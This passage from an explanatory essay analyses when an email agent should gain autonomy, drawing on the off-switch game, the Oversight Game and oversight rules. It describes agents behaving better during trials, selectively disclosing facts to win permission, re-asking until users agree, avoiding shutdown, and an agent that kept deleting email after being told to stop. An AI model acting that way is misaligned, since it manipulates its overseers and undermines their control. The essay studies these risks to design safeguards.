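It seems safe to let an agent propose taking on more work and a person decide whether it should, if the agent can spot work it could usefully take over, the person can judge the proposal, and refusing has little downside. The person can then accept the good proposals and ignore the rest.

Agents do notice things that people miss. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), which announced an earlier feature that does research unprompted, argues that a system that waits for questions is "limited by what you know to ask for". The forgotten invoice and Rouse's argument about overloaded operators both support this.

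But an agent can notice a forgotten invoice more easily than it can judge its own fitness for a job. The email agent can count the replies the consultant left unchanged, though it may not know that she reads them partly to remember what she has promised her clients. Letting the agent send replies without her review would save her time but leave her less informed at her next meeting, even if every reply was correct.

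Agents may also overrate their own work, because language models are often overconfident and tend to favour their own answers when grading. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent can sound confident without having shown that it is competent, and that users may then rely on its errors.

If the agent did the grading, the consultant therefore has reason to discount a claim such as "my replies are now as good as yours". Its count of unchanged replies is better evidence because she could check it.

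### What 200 clean replies prove

Suppose someone independent had checked all 200 replies and found no errors. If each reply has the same chance p of containing an error, the chance that all 200 are correct is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. A higher error rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20, so statisticians call 1.5% the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence. When a check finds no errors, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked, which here is 3/200, or 1.5%.

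The number of cases checked may be much smaller than the number approved. If the consultant read only 40 of the replies and approved the rest unread, the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%. If she read them all but would notice only half of any errors, her 200 checks count as about 100, and the bound is 3%. The table adds the result for a reader who catches 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The last column assumes the agent sends 600 replies a month.

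| What lies behind "200 replies, no errors" | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| An independent checker examined all 200 and missed nothing | 1.5% | 9 |
| The user read all 200 and would notice half the errors | 3% | 18 |
| The user read 40 | 7.5% | 45 |
| The user read all 200 and would notice 13.6% of errors | 11% | 66 |

The agent would send the consultant the same message in all four cases. Even if the message were true, she couldn't tell from it whether to expect at most nine errors a month or as many as 66.

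The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the 200 replies because they were error-free. An agent with a true error rate of 1.5% has about a 5% chance of getting any particular 200 replies right. But if it can wait for a good run before asking, it has roughly an even chance of getting 200 in a row right within its first 1,000 replies. The consultant should therefore look at the whole record or fix the test period in advance.

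An average error rate can hide errors in the replies that matter most. If one reply in 20 deals with a complaint or a contract, the record contains only ten of these. Ten correct replies are compatible with an error rate as high as 26% on such messages (the 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small numbers, gives 30%). If a single type of mistake could lose her a client, she might want it to occur in fewer than one in 10,000 replies. Showing that would take about 30,000 checked replies without such a mistake, or more than four years of email at 20 replies a day.

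Finally, the agent earned its record while the consultant was reviewing its work. Mirsky and colleagues note that an agent can model how its behaviour will affect what people delegate to it later. Such an agent might take more care during the trial than afterwards. Even an agent with no such strategy will face different conditions after the trial, because the consultant will no longer be there to fix a reply that the agent is unsure about.

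### How a request can change the answer

The consultant also depends on the agent to describe what it is asking for. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent can steer a person's decision by choosing which facts to disclose, even if they are all true. The email agent could mention the 200 unchanged replies and leave out that the consultant had approved most of them within two seconds.

Studies of app permissions suggest that simply including a reason with a request can make people more willing to agree. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed 772 smartphone users for *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphone User Behavior* (2014). Users were significantly more likely to approve requests that came with an explanation, but its content made little difference. In *Explanation Beats Context* (2021), Elbitar and colleagues tested 473 people's responses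 to the timing of app requests and the reasons given for them, and found that the reasons mattered more.

The layout of a choice can have a larger effect. For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans an identity-protection service of doubtful value. When the choice was a plain yes or no, 11.3% accepted. When the screen labelled yes as "recommended" and added steps to decline, 25.8% accepted. With still more obstacles, including screens that people had to wait through before refusing, 41.9% accepted.

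None of these experiments involved an AI agent that people had worked with for weeks. The effect could be weaker for a consultant who knows her agent's habits, or stronger, because the agent can tailor its wording to her and ask when she is tired. Researchers could test this by varying the wording and timing of a request while keeping the permission sought and the agent's track record the same. They would also need to include cases where granting the permission is a bad idea, or they could not tell persuasion from good advice.

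### Is refusing cheap?

The consultant can refuse a request in a second, but she then has to keep reading every reply, and the agent may ask again. If she agrees, the requests stop. She keeps her authority only if she refuses every time, because a single yes gives it to the agent.

Suppose that each time the agent asks, there is a 5% chance that the user agrees without thinking. If it asks every week, the chance that she does so at least once in a year is 93%. If it asks every three months, the chance is 19%. Montgomery's students faced a similar pressure on a smaller scale, since the computer's signals continued for as long as they ignored them. A designer could make an agent wait several months after a refusal before asking again, unless the user raises the matter or the evidence has changed.

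If the overseer refuses, the refusal also has to take effect. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes how an agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. Lambert blames this kind of failure on relying on the model to limit itself, since an instruction in a prompt is only one of many influences on what a model does. He recommends enforcing limits in the software around the model. For example, if an email program requires the consultant to press a key before anything leaves her outbox, that limit applies even if the agent ignores her instructions.

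### The off-switch game

Designers could rely less on outside controls if an agent had its own reason to want its human overseer's judgment. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out when an agent would have such a reason.

A robot wants what a person wants, but it is unsure how much the person would value an action it is considering. The person knows what the action is worth. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off.

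Suppose the email agent estimates an 80% chance that sending replies without review would benefit the consultant by 10 points, and a 20% chance that it would harm her by 30.

| The agent's choice | If the permission is good (80%) | If it is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start sending without asking | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Drop the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 8 |

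Asking is worth 6 points more than the best alternative, because the consultant would block the change in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. In general, where U is the value of the action to the person and E is the average over the agent's beliefs,

gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person always judges correctly, the agent never expects to lose by deferring, and it expects to gain whenever it thinks the action might help but might also do harm. In that case the agent defers out of self-interest, without a rule requiring it to.

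The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the permission is good, acting is worth 9.6 points and asking 9.9, so a half-point penalty for interrupting would outweigh the gain. If it is certain, it gains nothing by asking. An agent that overrates its work will therefore see less reason to consult anyone, just as the office agent Friday would stop waiting for its user sooner.

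The result also depends on the person's judgment. Suppose the consultant accepts 90% of good proposals and 86.4% of bad ones. Asking her is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30, or about 2.0 points, no more than acting without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the more uncertain the robot is, the more human error it should tolerate before it stops deferring.

The agent may also know things that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that even a robot that shares a perfectly rational person's goals can sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, because the person might switch it off without knowing what the robot knows. An email agent that has read every message in a long thread has this advantage over a user who sees only its request.

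### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent decides at each step whether to act on its own ("play") or "ask". At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The person can correct the action or stop the agent |

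Each player's payoff depends on how the task turns out and on the effort of asking or overseeing. The game lasts many steps, so both players can learn when caution is worth the effort.

The main result applies if the game is a "Markov potential game". In such a game, one shared quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player gains or loses by changing their own strategy. When the agent starts to ask less often and the person's strategy stays the same, the effect on the person has two parts:

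change for the person = change for the agent + change in what the agent's asking costs or gives the person directly

Overman and Bayati assume, roughly, that the second part is not negative when the agent asks less, meaning that being asked is at best neutral for the person, apart from the benefits already counted in the shared potential. Under that assumption, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the person. In a simple grid simulation, the researchers added hazards after the agent had finished training. The agent learned to ask when it was uncertain, the person learned to oversee when necessary, and together they avoided the hazards.

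The guarantee depends on tying the agent's gains to the person's before the agent gets more freedom. Suppose a company rewards its email agent with one point for each reply sent, and one reply would lose the consultant 30 points. If the agent asks her first, she refuses and it gets nothing. If it sends the reply without asking, it gains a point. The agent gains from sending replies she would have stopped, so the guarantee does not cover this case.

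Both games also give the person a chance to decide. In the off-switch game the robot can wait for a decision, and in the Oversight Game the agent can ask again at the next step. If the consultant granted standing permission, however, she would have no part in any later decision unless the agent consulted her. To judge the request, she would have to foresee all the replies it covers, which is much harder than judging one reply.

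### Authority that flows back but not forward

A simple safeguard is to let an agent give up authority at any time but never take more by itself. The email agent could go back to drafting when it meets an unusual message or finds it has made a mistake, but it would need the consultant's agreement to regain the authority it gave up. This rule would gradually shift authority towards the person, whereas authority shifted towards the machine under the Air Force's first performance rule for drones.

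An unexpected return of control can be dangerous in a car, but an email can usually wait until the person has time. The main risk with email is that drafts pile up when the person is busy. The rule also does nothing about careless approval, after which the agent may keep its new authority indefinitely.

An expiry date limits that damage. The consultant could grant the permission for 30 days or 500 replies, after which the agent would go back to drafting unless she renewed it. If she did nothing, authority would return to her instead of passing to the agent, as it did under Friday's five-minute rule. But if renewing takes one click every month, she will soon do it without thinking, so a renewal request is more useful if it comes with new evidence.

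That evidence should come from a source other than the agent. A colleague could read a sample of replies without knowing which were the agent's, or the mail program could count how often clients wrote back to correct something. A second AI model could check far more replies than a person, though it might miss the same mistakes as the first, especially if the same company made both.

The consultant can continue random checks after she gives permission. If she reads one of the agent's 20 replies each day and recognises 80% of the errors she sees, she has about a 92% chance of discovering within a month that the error rate has risen to 10%. By the end of that month the agent will have sent about 60 faulty replies, so random checks can detect a decline but not prevent harm. The mail program should pick the replies, and the agent should not know which ones she will read.

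These checks would be a lot of work for one person, and most users lack the skills to test an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes having outsiders do part of this work. It defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The email agent is asking, roughly, to move its user from approver to observer.

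Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work in a given setting. Testers could help set that level by measuring how little human involvement the agent needs to reach a required score. The proposal treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer could sell a very capable agent that still asks before it acts.

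A certificate would correct for the agent's overconfidence and the user's lack of time. It would be little guide to how the agent would do with the consultant's own clients, and a change to the underlying model could make it outdated within weeks. It works better as a limit on the authority an agent can be given than as permission to use that authority. For example, the certifier could rule out unreviewed replies about contracts and let the consultant decide about the rest.

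With these safeguards, the agent's request might read: "May I confirm meeting times without review for the next 30 days? Your assistant checked 200 of these replies, picked at random, and found no errors. I will still show you anything that mentions money, and you will see one reply a day." The consultant could judge this far more easily than a request to handle her email, and a wrong decision would do her less harm.

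### What Microsoft and the EU would require

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models, which, as THE Journal reported, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. An email agent that followed the code would not send a reply without the consultant's permission, even if the client was waiting.

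That would help keep a refusal in effect, but it would not make the agent's request more informative. A rule learned in training is also less reliable than one the mail program enforces. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

The European Union puts the duty on the companies that make the systems. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

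- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

This list is close to the three conditions for meaningful oversight, and it covers more than a right to refuse. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 has no specific rule about a system that proposes to widen its own authority. A provider could comply with Article 14 by supplying a clear screen and a working stop button, and the overseer could still approve a bad proposal.

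The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. An ordinary email assistant is in neither group, so Article 14 would not usually cover the consultant's agent. It could cover an agent that sorts job applications, even one that works by email.

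### The cost of saying no

Strict limits have drawbacks too. If the agent is as good as its record suggests, the consultant spends hours each month reading correct replies. She may also read them less carefully as they pile up, as Anthropic's testers did with their prompts. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests burden users, and that referring a decision to someone who lacks the context, time or expertise achieves little. Refusing the agent's proposal can therefore preserve a review that is mostly a formality.

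Whether a review is worth keeping depends on what it saves:

time saved per reply = error rate × chance that the reader catches the error × time the error would cost

Suppose 1.5% of the agent's replies contain a mistake, and the consultant catches 80% of mistakes when she reads the replies. If a mistake about a meeting takes 20 minutes to sort out, reading a reply saves an average of 14 seconds. If reading takes 30 seconds, she would do better to let the agent send these replies without reading them first. If a mistake about a contract takes ten hours to repair, reading saves an average of more than seven minutes per reply, and she should keep doing it.

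Fatigue changes the second answer. If she reads so many routine replies that she catches only 5% of errors, reading a contract reply saves her 27 seconds, less time than the reading takes. She could therefore review contracts better if she stopped reviewing meeting times, provided she used some of the time saved to read the contract replies properly.

The objection is strongest for work that is frequent, easy to check and easy to undo, but it is a much weaker reason to let the agent decide which work that is. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that users should be able to constrain an agent without specifying every action, and that an agent with more autonomy should still respect the limits they have chosen. The consultant could let the agent send meeting confirmations without her reading them, but keep control of any message that mentions a price, a deadline or a complaint. If the agent thinks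 she has set the limit in the wrong place, it can tell her when the permission comes up for renewal.
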